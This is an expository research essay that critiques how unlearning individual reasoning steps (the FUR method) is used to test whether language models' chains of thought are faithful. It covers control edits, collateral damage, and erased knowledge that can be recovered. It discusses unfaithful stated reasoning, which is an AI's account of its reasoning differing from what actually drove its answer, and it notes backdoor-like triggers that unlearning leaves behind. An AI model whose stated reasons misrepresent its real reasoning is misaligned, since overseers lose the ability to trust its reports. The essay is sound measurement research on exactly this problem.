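The gap in flipped answers between real and irrelevant edits also shrank as models got larger, from 22.0 points in the 3B model to 14.2 in the 8B model and 1.9 in the 70B model. On StrategyQA, irrelevant edits to the 70B model flipped more answers than real ones. With at most 250 chains per dataset, a gap of under five points in either direction could easily be chance, so FUR showed little effect in the 70B model beyond that of irrelevant edits.

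Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, but they leave that for future work. The edits may also have removed less of each step from the 70B model, because the researchers reused the 8B model's learning rates. The edits did have some effect, though, since irrelevant edits flipped almost as many answers in the 70B model as in the 8B model.

The edits also changed the models' chains of thought. Mitsuhashi and colleagues compared the text from before and after each edit using ROUGE, a family of scores that measure overlap in words and phrases, with 1 for identical texts. For the 8B model, the average was 0.35 after unlearning a real step and 0.48 after unlearning an irrelevant one. Since unlearning an irrelevant step also changed the text, a rewritten chain of thought doesn't establish that the edit removed the old reason either.

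### Why high specificity didn't reveal this

FUR already had checks against damage, but the control edits mostly pass them, with specificity above 95% in most cases. The control edits also left the stated reason largely intact, lowering the target step's probability only 11% as much as real edits did. Zaman and Srivastava used the same efficacy and specificity checks when they ran FUR, so their results could have the same problem.

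Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Specificity describes how often one edit changes the answer to one question, whereas a chain counts as faithful if any of several edits changes its answer. Suppose each edit leaves an answer alone with probability $S$, the edits are independent and no step matters. A chain of $n$ steps then has at least one chance flip with probability

$$1 - S^{n}.$$

For Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, Tutek and colleagues report a specificity of 97.7% and an average of 4.24 steps per chain. That gives $1 - 0.977^{4.24} \approx 0.094$, so about 9% of chains would count as faithful by chance. The irrelevant-step control gave 23.9%. The table repeats the calculation for the other combinations that both groups tested.

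| Model | Dataset | Specificity (%) | Steps per chain | Predicted chance flips (%) | Flips from irrelevant steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | ARC-Challenge | 98.3 | 4.36 | 7.2 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenBookQA | 97.7 | 4.24 | 9.4 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sports | 98.1 | 3.96 | 7.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | StrategyQA | 95.7 | 3.90 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARC-Challenge | 98.1 | 7.25 | 13.0 | 36.4 |
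| Llama 3.2 3B | OpenBookQA | 96.1 | 6.71 | 23.4 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Sports | 96.6 | 7.29 | 22.3 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | StrategyQA | 96.9 | 8.45 | 23.4 | 41.6 |

Accumulated chance flips are a large part of the background. But in every row, irrelevant edits caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as many flips as the formula predicts, so something other than chance also causes flips.

The five iterations per step could account for much of the difference. Tutek and colleagues average specificity over the iterations but count a flip in any one of them. The iterations aren't independent, because each continues from the last. Treating them as independent would give an OpenBookQA chain about 21 chances to flip instead of four and raise the prediction to 39%, which is too high. If the damage instead builds up evenly and a flipped answer stays flipped, an average of 2.3% changed answers means 3.8% at the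 last iteration, and the prediction becomes about 15%.

An answer may also change because it was nearly tied with another. If a model gives No a probability of 0.51 and Yes 0.49, almost any change to the weights might flip its answer. Studies of quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, offer good evidence for this because rounding the weights isn't aimed at any particular fact. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) compared models with their rounded versions. For one model, questions on which its top probability was below 0.7 made up 16% of the set but accounted for 86% to 100% of the flips, depending on the quantization format.

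Near ties help explain which answers flip, but they don't explain the gap by themselves. If the same few undecided questions flip repeatedly, FUR still counts each of their chains only once, so the share of chains with a flip is lower than the formula predicts for a given specificity. FUR also excludes questions on which the direct answer and the chain of thought disagree, which probably removes many near ties. Near ties could widen the gap only if the tested questions were closer to ties than the 20 questions used to measure specificity. Tutek and colleagues draw those 20 once and reuse them for every edit, so an unusually stable draw would inflate all the specificity figures for that dataset.

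The biggest problem is probably that specificity measures damage on 20 other questions rather than on the tested one. When FUR unlearns a word, the input includes the tested question and the earlier steps. In Mitsuhashi and colleagues' example, the irrelevant sentence replaces the target after the original earlier steps, so the training apparently still runs on the tested question's text. The 20 other questions aren't used this way, and the retain set partly protects them because it consists of reasoning about other questions from the same dataset. An edit could easily disrupt the model's processing of the compact disc question and leave those 20 answers unchanged.

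### Unlearning does most damage near its target

Research on unlearning for privacy and safety supports this explanation. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) made two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages, using 100 different sets. After gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic and 2.4-fold on unrelated topics. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 percentage points respectively.

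NPO, the loss that FUR uses, did much less damage in these experiments, but the damage followed the same order. The experiments also unlearned fifty passages, far more text than the single sentence FUR unlearns. So the sizes of these effects don't apply to FUR, though the pattern may well.

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, mapped the damage in finer detail. They tested versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to forget knowledge relevant to biological weapons, using eight methods other than NPO. They asked more than 350,000 questions at increasing distances from the forgotten topics. All eight versions lost the most accuracy close to the target, and accuracy recovered further away in nearly all of them. Earlier evaluations of the same methods had found minimal losses on MMLU, which Tutek and colleagues also used. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*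 (2026) similarly argues that standard unlearning benchmarks test retained knowledge with questions too far in meaning from the forgotten text.

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, used NPO, together with ordinary training on text it should retain, to make Mistral 7B forget 50 harmful samples about subjects such as weapons and drugs. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed, from 53.5% to 53.6%. They also wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forgotten text and had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 10. None of the original model's answers scored 1, but 31.7% of the unlearned model's did, and these were typically incomplete or gibberish. The edit was much heavier than FUR's, since training continued until the model stopped giving harmful answers, but it shows that MMLU can miss substantial damage near the target.

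MMLU accuracy can also stay level while many individual answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that quantization changed accuracy by no more than about 2% but switched up to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds of switch largely cancel out. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so a larger share of wrong answers change, and some of them become right. For FUR too, counting changed MMLU answers would have been a better check than measuring accuracy.

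Words in the question may also cause the edited model to misbehave. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, studied several unlearning methods, including the combination of NPO and a KL penalty that FUR uses. They found that a single word from the forgotten text can make a model misbehave on an otherwise unrelated question. They compare this to a backdoor, where a model has been trained to react abnormally to a trigger, though here nobody planted it on purpose.

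In the FUR example, the step about compact discs and the question both contain "compact", "Washington" and "disc" or "discs", so the edit could flip the answer by disrupting how the model handles those words, without removing the date. An irrelevant sentence won't expose this problem because it shares few words with the target, but a shuffled step might. This could explain why, on ARC-Challenge, shuffled steps flipped 20 percentage points more of the 3B model's chains than irrelevant sentences did.

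### How much to subtract

Mitsuhashi and colleagues correct FUR's score by subtracting the control rate:

$$\Delta_{\text{control}} = \text{FF} - \text{FF}_{\text{control}},$$

where FF is the share of chains with at least one flip. For the 8B model, this leaves 14.2% with irrelevant steps as the control and 11.6% with shuffled ones. Whether 14.2% is the share of faithful chains depends on how the two kinds of flip overlap.

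Let $r$ be the share of chains whose answer would flip because the model lost a step's content, and $b$ the share whose answer would flip from damage alone. A chain flips if either happens, so

$$\text{FF} = r + b - P(\text{both}).$$

Subtracting $b$ leaves $r - P(\text{both})$. That is the share of chains where losing the content changes the answer and damage alone wouldn't have. It equals $r$ only if the two never coincide on the same chain, and there is no good reason to expect that. If they are independent, then $P(\text{both}) = rb$, and solving for $r$ gives

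$$r = \frac{\text{FF} - b}{1 - b} = \frac{36.3 - 22.1}{100 - 22.1} \approx 18\%.$$

The 18% estimate also assumes that damage and the loss of content flip chains independently. If damage only flips chains that losing the content would have flipped anyway, $r$ is the full 36.3%. So if the control measures $b$ correctly, $r$ could be anywhere from 14.2% to 36.3%.

The true figure is probably above 18%, because a near-tied answer should flip easily whether the edit erased the reason or damaged the model. In image classifiers, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that two tools for converting a model to lower precision flipped the same inputs 31.8 times more often than if their flips were independent. The evidence from language models is more mixed. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that rounding two small models' weights to 4 bits changed which questions they answered differently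 when the options were reordered, especially in the smaller model. Neither paper studied unlearning, so how much real and background flips overlap under FUR is an open question.

The choice of formula also affects comparisons between models. Subtraction lowers the scores of fragile models most. The 3B model has a background rate of 45.6%, so its corrected score cannot exceed 54.4%, even if every chain is faithful. It scores 22.0% by subtraction, about one and a half times the 8B model's score. The independence formula, applied to the averages, gives it 40%, more than twice the 8B model's 18%. Both formulas give about 2% for the 70B model.

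Both also assume that a real edit does the same background damage as the control. The real edit might do more, because a real step is closer in topic to the question, or the control might do more, because an irrelevant sentence may happen to contain something useful. Mitsuhashi and colleagues acknowledge that sentences of similar length can change the weights by different amounts, and that it is debatable whether the subtraction isolates the effect of unlearning.

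The loss function could make the control edit damage the model more than the real edit does. The gradient of a word's log probability with respect to the model's score for that word is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the word's current probability. Models usually give fairly high probabilities to the words in their own reasoning. An irrelevant or scrambled sentence consists mostly of words the model didn't expect, so $1 - p$ is close to 1 and the gradient is larger. Depending on how the optimiser rescales its updates, this could overstate the background and make the corrected scores too low.

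### Does stronger unlearning prove that the reasons mattered?

Tutek and colleagues offer another argument that flips come from erasure. Across their trials, efficacy and the share of chains with a flip correlated at 0.889, meaning the answer tended to change more often when unlearning a step was more thorough. They interpret this as a sign that the chains are generally faithful.

Each point in this correlation is an average over 30 questions for one combination of model, dataset and learning rate. Raising the learning rate makes the whole edit stronger, including any damage. These are the trials for two models on TruthfulQA:

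| Model | Learning rate | Efficacy (%) | Specificity (%) | Chains with a flip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.000001 | 10.8 | 99.1 | 30.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.000003 | 40.8 | 94.6 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.000005 | 57.4 | 84.9 | 83.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00001 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 90.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00003 | 80.2 | 41.2 | 93.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.000005 | 1.0 | 99.9 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00001 | 4.3 | 99.5 | 46.7 |
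| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00003 | 24.9 | 95.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00005 | 47.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0001 | 69.4 | 63.0 | 100.0 |

Specificity falls as efficacy and flips rise. Across all 93 trials that Tutek and colleagues list, the correlation between specificity and flips is −0.76. Efficacy predicts flips better, but specificity is a crude measure of damage, for the reasons above. Stronger edits would produce more flips even if damage caused every one, so the 0.889 correlation between efficacy and flips can't distinguish erasure from damage.

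The weakest edits are more informative. At the second-lowest learning rate, Llama 3.2 3B's steps lost only 4.3% of their probability on average, yet the answer changed in 14 of 30 chains. For Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, two of 30 chains flipped at an average efficacy of 0.4%. A few steps may have lost much more than the average, but erasure probably didn't cause most of these flips. Mitsuhashi and colleagues didn't run their controls on TruthfulQA, where both Llama models had their highest flip rates, so the background flip rate on that dataset is unknown.

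Running control edits, which target irrelevant content, at every learning rate would help separate the two explanations. If control edits flipped answers about as often as real edits throughout, the correlation would mostly reflect damage. If the gap between them widened as efficacy rose, at least while specificity stayed high, that would be decent evidence that erasing the reason affects the answer.

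### What a sound study would need

No published FUR experiment has all of the following, though none of them requires a new method.

- **Matched irrelevant edits.** The irrelevant edits should change the model about as much as the real one, for instance by the size of the weight change, and not merely use a sentence of the same length. Several are better than one. If a step's effect is larger than that of 19 well-matched controls, the odds of that happening by chance are one in 20.
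- **Shuffled edits.** These help to separate losing a claim from losing its words. Because they may remove some of the claim too, a study should report them next to the irrelevant edits instead of choosing one.
- **A fixed stopping point and a score per step.** Researchers should choose the iteration in advance. The share of steps that flip the answer, which Sun and colleagues use, doesn't automatically grow with the length of the chain, but it still includes chance flips and needs its own control.
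- **Nearby questions.** For the compact disc example, these might ask whether compact discs are round or whether Washington was a general. Neither depends on when the disc was invented, so if those answers change, the edit has damaged the topic.
- **Starting probabilities.** A flip from 0.95 is much more convincing than a flip from 0.51. Reporting results separately for confident answers would show how much of the flip rate comes from near ties.
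- **Results for each chain.** Researchers should publish which chains flipped under the real edit, the control, both or neither. Averages hide the overlap, which is what the subtraction depends on.
- **Changed answers on a general exam.** These should accompany accuracy, which can stay the same while many answers change.

The extra computing is practical for small models. Unlearning every step once took Tutek and colleagues about two and a half hours per dataset, so running 19 controls for each step would add roughly two days, plus the time to get the new answers.

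## Was the knowledge removed, and can it come back?

Control edits estimate how many answers change because of the unlearning procedure itself, but they don't show whether a real edit removed the stated reason. FUR checks this with efficacy, which covers only one wording of the reason. In experiments with other unlearning methods, models often kept facts they had stopped stating, so an edited model could still be using the compact disc's date to answer No.

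Unlearning the step that dates the first compact discs to the 1980s could have any of these results:

- The model is less likely to write that particular sentence.
- The model no longer gives the date in any wording, even when the question asks for it directly.
- The model can no longer use the date to work out an answer, whether or not it states the date.

The causal test works only if the edit stops the model from using the date. But efficacy measures only how much the edit changes the probability of the original sentence, given the same preceding text.

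### What an efficacy of 43% means

It isn't clear how much less likely the sentence becomes. Tutek and colleagues describe their probability as length-normalised and print it, for a step $s$ of $T$ tokens, as

$$p(s) = \frac{1}{T}\prod_{j=1}^{T} p(t_j \mid \text{earlier text}).$$

The $1/T$ is outside the product, so it cancels in the efficacy formula. If $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities of the whole sentence before and after the edit, then

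$$E = \frac{P/T - P^*/T}{P/T} = 1 - \frac{P^*}{P}.$$

For Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, average efficacy was 43%. If a ten-token step loses 43% of its probability and the loss is spread evenly, each token keeps $0.57^{1/10} \approx 0.945$ of its probability. If "1980s" had a probability of 0.90 before the edit, it would now have 0.85. Even if the whole loss fell on that one word, its probability would still be 0.51, more than all the alternatives combined.

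But length normalisation usually means taking the $T$-th root of the product, which gives a per-token average. If the code does this, a typical token loses 43% of its probability and the sentence keeps only $0.57^{10} \approx 0.4\%$ of its own, so the model would almost never write it again.

So the same 43% could mean that a sentence is barely weaker or nearly gone. The published figures don't settle which probability the code uses. In the learning-rate trials, efficacy levelled off at about 81%, even at rates that ruined specificity. The probability of a whole sentence should fall almost to zero in a ruined model, so this plateau favours the per-token average. But efficacy would also level off near 80% if Tutek and colleagues averaged it over five measurements and took one of them before the first update had any effect. A paper that reports efficacy should say which probability it uses.

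### Looking for facts the model no longer states

The simplest way to look for leftover knowledge is to ask the same question in another format. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased 18 concepts, including Harry Potter and the Second World War, from two open models. They wrote each test question in a free-form and a multiple-choice version. One eraser they tested, the method from *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025), cut Gemma 2 2B's free-form accuracy from 52.3% to 2.1%. Multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 32.9%, above the 25% expected from guessing. The model could still recognise some answers that it could no longer produce. Recognition is what matters for FUR, because FUR uses multiple-choice answers.

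Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, instead tried to bring erased facts back. They assembled facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and split them into five groups of 157. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. Retraining couldn't have taught the model the fifth group, so any of those facts that returned must still have been in the weights. Their measure was

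$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method tested that left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

To check that retraining didn't reveal the held-out answers, they also invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen these people reached at most 31.2% on the held-out group after retraining on the others, not far above guessing. They then taught the model all the birth years by fine-tuning and made it unlearn them. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, so facts added by fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. The date of the compact disc was learned in pretraining, so experiments with invented facts may make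 unlearning look more thorough than it would be in FUR.

This test can't be applied to FUR as it stands, because FUR erases one sentence at a time and leaves no other erased facts to retrain on. Even where the test can be applied, a low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some of them might not bring back the rest.

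Researchers can also look for a fact in the activations with a probe, a small model trained to read information from another model's internal values. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at each layer of several unlearned models. One question was when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, the loss that FUR uses, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, but a probe four layers from the end gave the correct year, 2005.

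They also explain how a model can hold information that never reaches its output. The last layer turns an internal vector $R$ into a score for every token, $WR + b$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose that for some direction $v$, the vector $Wv$ has the same number $\lambda$ in every position. Moving $R$ by any amount $c$ along $v$ then raises every score equally:

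$$\text{softmax}(W(R + cv) + b) = \text{softmax}(WR + b + c\lambda\mathbf{1}) = \text{softmax}(WR + b).$$

A model could encode a date along $v$ without changing any output probability. Reisizadeh and colleagues prove more generally that a direction which almost cancels leaks only a little information.

If the probe gets one year right, it could be a lucky guess from context. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) notes that a probe's accuracy gives a lower bound on what the activations contain only when researchers compare it with a suitable baseline. The best baseline is a model that never learned the fact.

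### Testing the measurements on known cases

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) built such baselines using 156 invented people, each with a birth city from a list of 12. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, most of these birth cities. The facts to forget were the birth cities of 48 of these people. For comparison, Kaleem trained some models without those 48, so they had never known the facts. In others, Kaleem applied NPO only to the upper layers and froze the rest. These models stopped giving the cities, but their lower layers still processed every input exactly as before, so the facts were still there.

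Questions couldn't distinguish the models that hid the facts from those that had never learned them. Kaleem scored each comparison by the chance that a randomly chosen person gets a higher score in the model under test than in a never-taught model, so 0.5 means no difference. Paraphrased questions gave 0.51 to 0.58. Internal measurements distinguished the models better, as the table shows for both model sizes. The last column is for ordinary NPO, which can change every layer.

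| Measurement | Facts hidden by upper layers | Ordinary NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last layer | 0.81–0.89 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Best reading of the city from the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 | 0.32–0.55 |
| Gain on held-out people after retraining on the others | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Log probability of the correct city | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

After ordinary NPO, the probes suggested that the facts were gone, yet retraining brought them back faster than a never-taught model could learn to guess them. In Qwen, the average gain was 70% to 84% of the way from the never-taught model's gain to the original model's. A probe that finds nothing therefore doesn't show that the facts are gone from the weights. With only 48 people, a score of 0.58 could be chance, and Kaleem ran the retraining on only one never-taught model. Still, all five NPO models scored above 0.5. The two kinds of measurement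 usually agree more closely. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found strong correlations between the knowledge left in models' internal representations and how easily others could recover it.

The bottom row of the table shows a different problem, which is that NPO made the correct city much less likely than it would be for a model that didn't know the answer. A never-taught GPT-2 gave the correct city an average log probability of −9.0, or about 1 in 8,000. After NPO, the average was −33 or lower, which is at most about 1 in 200 trillion. Part of the drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the scores for people whom neither model had ever seen, but the scores for the forgotten people fell further.

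FUR's edits are much gentler than Kaleem's, which ran for hundreds of updates. An efficacy of 43% lowers the log probability by only about 0.57, either for the whole sentence or per token. At the learning rates that Tutek and colleagues chose, failing to remove the fact seems a more serious risk than pushing its probability below what a model that never learned it would assign.

### What leftover knowledge does to the causal test

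If the model can still use the date after the edit, its answer can stay No, and FUR will fail to detect a reason that did drive the answer. This may happen most often where efficacy is lowest, as with Phi-3 mini on TruthfulQA.

The opposite error occurs when an answer flips because the edit suppressed the step's words, even though the date is still available to the model. In Llama 3 8B, the shuffled edits from Mitsuhashi and colleagues flipped only slightly more answers than irrelevant edits did, which suggests that suppressing the words adds little to the general damage. The gap was wider for the 3B model.

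A stronger edit could also give the model a wrong belief instead of only removing the correct one. Without knowledge of when compact discs appeared, a model would spread its guesses over many dates. If NPO pushed the probability of the correct date far below what such guessing would give it, the model might favour any decade except the 1980s. If its answer to the Washington question then changed, the date would still matter to the answer, but the size of the change would overstate how much the answer depended on knowing it.

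Recovering a fact by retraining doesn't show that the model was using it when FUR recorded the answer. The edited weights might still contain the date even though the model can't retrieve it from the question, and retraining might restore that ability. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erased material could return even after fine-tuning on unrelated material, with the weights moving almost straight back towards their old values. A company that wants to delete private information should count this as a failure, but the edit would still be good enough for the causal test if the model couldn't use the date when it answered.

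Deeb and Roger's definition of removal is therefore stricter than the causal test needs. They ask us to imagine that the true answer had been different, say that the World Health Organization was founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If the unlearning worked, nobody should be able to tell from the weights which of the two years the model had originally learned. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ must be zero:

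$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0.$$

An edited model can fail this standard and still be unable to use the fact. For example, a probe may recover a date from activations that the later layers don't use.

A more relevant check would be to ask the edited model other questions that need the date, in the same direct-answer format, such as "Are compact discs older than cassettes?" or "Could a family have owned a compact disc player in 1965?" If the model answers these as confidently as before, its unchanged No about Washington is very weak evidence that the answer didn't need the date. If it now does no better than guessing, the unchanged No is much stronger evidence. These questions would also have to avoid the shortcuts that the Washington question allows, such as treating compact discs as modern.

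### Teaching the fact again

A reversal check could show whether a flip came from losing the date. Suppose the edit changed the answer from No to Yes. A researcher would teach the edited model the date again, using new wording that mentions neither Washington nor the answer, and confirm that the model can use the date to answer other questions. If losing the date caused the flip, the answer should go back to No.

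The check needs a control because fine-tuning on unrelated text can undo an edit. The researcher should train another copy of the edited model for just as long on an irrelevant sentence, and perhaps a third copy on a false date such as the 1780s. If only the true date brings back the answer No, this is good evidence that the missing date caused the flip. If the irrelevant sentence brings it back just as well, the original edit probably did general damage that further training repaired. If No doesn't return although the model can use the date again, the edit must have changed something else that affected the answer.

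The extra questions are needed because facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may not connect to the rest of a model's knowledge the way facts from pretraining do. If the model could only recite the date, a failure to return would be hard to interpret.

Neither Tutek and colleagues nor Mitsuhashi and colleagues report such a check, and no published test of stated reasons seems to include one. The closest work is *RESTOR*, a 2025 framework for evaluating unlearning. It trains models on false statements about 50 entities, makes them unlearn those statements, and then uses 1,051 facts to test whether their original knowledge returns. *RESTOR* therefore reverses training on false statements rather than an erasure, and it doesn't test whether an answer depended on one of the facts. Running the reversal check on FUR would take only one short extra round of training for each flip, plus the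 controls.

### More precise erasers

Tutek and colleagues expect better unlearning methods to improve their test, and name CRISP and PISCES as possible replacements for NPO. Both use sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. These directions are called features, and many correspond to a recognisable topic.

Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, introduced PISCES, which edits the same feed-forward matrix as FUR but without any training. A feed-forward layer's output is a weighted sum of the rows of that matrix, so an autoencoder built for the outputs can also break down each row $v_i$:

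$$v_i \approx \sum_f m_{i,f}\, w_f,$$

where $w_f$ is the direction for feature $f$ and $m_{i,f}$ is its strength in that row. PISCES selects features by the words they promote or suppress in the output, and a person checks the selection. For Harry Potter, the relevant features would involve words like "Hogwarts". Wherever one of these features is strong, PISCES replaces $m_{i,f}$ with a negative value and rebuilds the row.

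CRISP uses training, but aims it at chosen features instead of words. It runs the model on text about the target concept and on harmless comparison text, and selects features that are active more often and more strongly on the target text. It then trains a low-rank correction to the weights with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{coherence}}.$$

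The unlearning term lowers the activity of the selected features on the target text. The retention term keeps the model's internal values on the comparison text close to their original values. The coherence term does the same for a small set of sentences related to the topic, so that the model can still write fluently about the topic.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested PISCES on 11 concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut free-form accuracy on the target concept to 7.7% of the original level and kept 87.6% of the accuracy on similar topics. After retraining on related text that didn't contain the answers, the model regained 65.4% of its original accuracy, compared with 93% to 103% for the four other methods they tried. In Gemma 2 2B, retraining restored about as much accuracy after MEMIT, one of the fact editors that Tutek and colleagues rejected, as after PISCES, but MEMIT kept only 38% of the accuracy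 on similar topics.

So PISCES is better at sparing nearby knowledge, which would help limit the damage that control edits reveal, but it still leaves much of the target knowledge in place. Suslik and colleagues, two of whom also worked on PISCES, left it out of their main comparison because it did poorly on multiple-choice questions, the format that FUR uses. After CRISP, retraining brought multiple-choice accuracy back to 55% in Gemma and 76% in Llama.

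Part of the problem may be which weights these methods edit. Suslik and colleagues argue that models also store knowledge in their token embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. They used a similar decomposition to subtract the target concept from the embeddings of a few dozen relevant tokens. When they added this edit to CRISP, accuracy after retraining was 42% instead of 55% in Gemma and 52% instead of 76% in Llama. On its own, the embedding edit cut Llama's multiple-choice accuracy from 84.4% to 45.8%, while random noise in the same embeddings only cut it to 76.9%, so the direction of the edit mattered. FUR doesn't change the embeddings, so any knowledge stored in those for "compact disc" remains after every edit.

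PISCES and CRISP can't simply replace NPO, though, because they need a model with a trained autoencoder and they erase whole concepts rather than single claims. Removing everything the model knows about compact discs would probably change its answer about Washington, whether or not the model had used the date. Testing step 2 would require an eraser that removes the date but leaves the model knowing that compact discs are round and shiny and play music.

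## What do a changed and an unchanged answer prove about the reasoning?

Even if an edit erased the compact disc's date completely and left everything else alone, the result would not settle whether step 2 is faithful. A changed answer about Washington would show that the model needed the date, but the model might not have used it in the way its chain of thought describes. An unchanged answer would show that the model could reach the same answer without the date, but it might still have used the date before the edit.

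### Explaining an unchanged answer

When unlearning each step leaves the answer unchanged, Tutek and colleagues see three possible explanations:

- The unlearning missed the reasoning that the model actually used.
- The model had several valid ways to reach the answer, and losing one made little difference.
- The chain of thought was unfaithful.

If edits could erase facts perfectly, that would mostly rule out the possibility that they missed the model's reasoning. Erasing each fact in the chain of thought in turn would disrupt that reasoning unless it relied on something the chain doesn't state, in which case the chain is unfaithful or at least badly incomplete. It is harder to distinguish an unfaithful chain from one that states one of several routes to the answer.

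Say the chain about Washington also mentions that sound recording dates from the nineteenth century. Washington died in 1799, so either this fact or the compact disc's date is enough to rule out the recording. Let the model's log odds of answering No be

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -1 + 4d + 4s,$$

where $d$ is 1 if the model has the compact disc's date and 0 if it doesn't, and $s$ is the same for the date of sound recording. With these invented numbers, unlearning gives:

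| Unlearned | Log odds of No | Probability of No | ff-soft | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0.999 | | No |
| Date of the compact disc | 3 | 0.953 | 0.05 | No |
| Date of sound recording | 3 | 0.953 | 0.05 | No |
| Both | −1 | 0.269 | 0.73 | Yes |

FUR restores the original weights after each step, so it never makes the edit in the last row. It would show that removing either date alone doesn't flip the answer, even though the model answers No only because it has at least one of them.

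Part of the trouble is measuring the effect as a change in probability. Each date contributes half of the total shift in log odds, but the model is so confident that losing one barely changes the probability. Reporting log odds alongside ff-soft would reveal such contributions. It wouldn't help if the model used the second fact only when the first was missing, because the log odds wouldn't change either.

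The constant, −1, represents what the model would guess if it knew neither date. If the constant were 1, the model would still answer No with a probability of 0.73 after both dates were erased. Erasing facts can't flip an answer that the model would guess without them, however much it relied on them. Tutek and colleagues don't list this explanation for an unchanged answer, but it could well be common on yes-or-no questions.

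### Overdetermination

According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), an outcome is usually defined as overdetermined when it has two or more distinct sets of causes that are each sufficient for it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies the idea to neural networks, using a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so anyone who tests the rocks by removing one at a time will conclude that neither broke the bottle.

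If Suzy's rock arrives first, philosophers call it preemption. Her rock broke the bottle, and Billy's would have done so otherwise. The difference matters for faithfulness:

- If the model used the compact disc's date and would otherwise have used the date of sound recording, step 2 is faithful.
- If it used both dates at once, step 2 is accurate but incomplete.
- If it used the date of sound recording and kept the compact disc's date in reserve, step 2 is unfaithful.

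Unlearning the compact disc's date leaves the answer at No in all three cases, and unlearning both dates flips it in all three. Even the second result shows only that the model had two routes to its answer. Researchers would have to look at what happened inside the model on the original run to find out which one it took.

A matched question can at least show that the model has another way to reach its answer. Franklin Roosevelt died in 1945, when people could record sound but not on compact discs. If the edited model says that Roosevelt's speeches could have been recorded live on compact disc but still answers No for Washington, the edit worked and something other than the edited fact supports the No.

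### Do models have backup routes?

Models often compensate for missing parts, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that disabling one attention layer during factual recall caused another layer to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) in several models, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

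The best-known case comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads help to write that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John". Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together has 1.9 times the summed effect of removing each head alone.

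Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant part if researchers measure each part only in the intact model. So they measure each head's effect with the three main heads in place and again with them removed, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the backups seem to be specific to the heads they replace.

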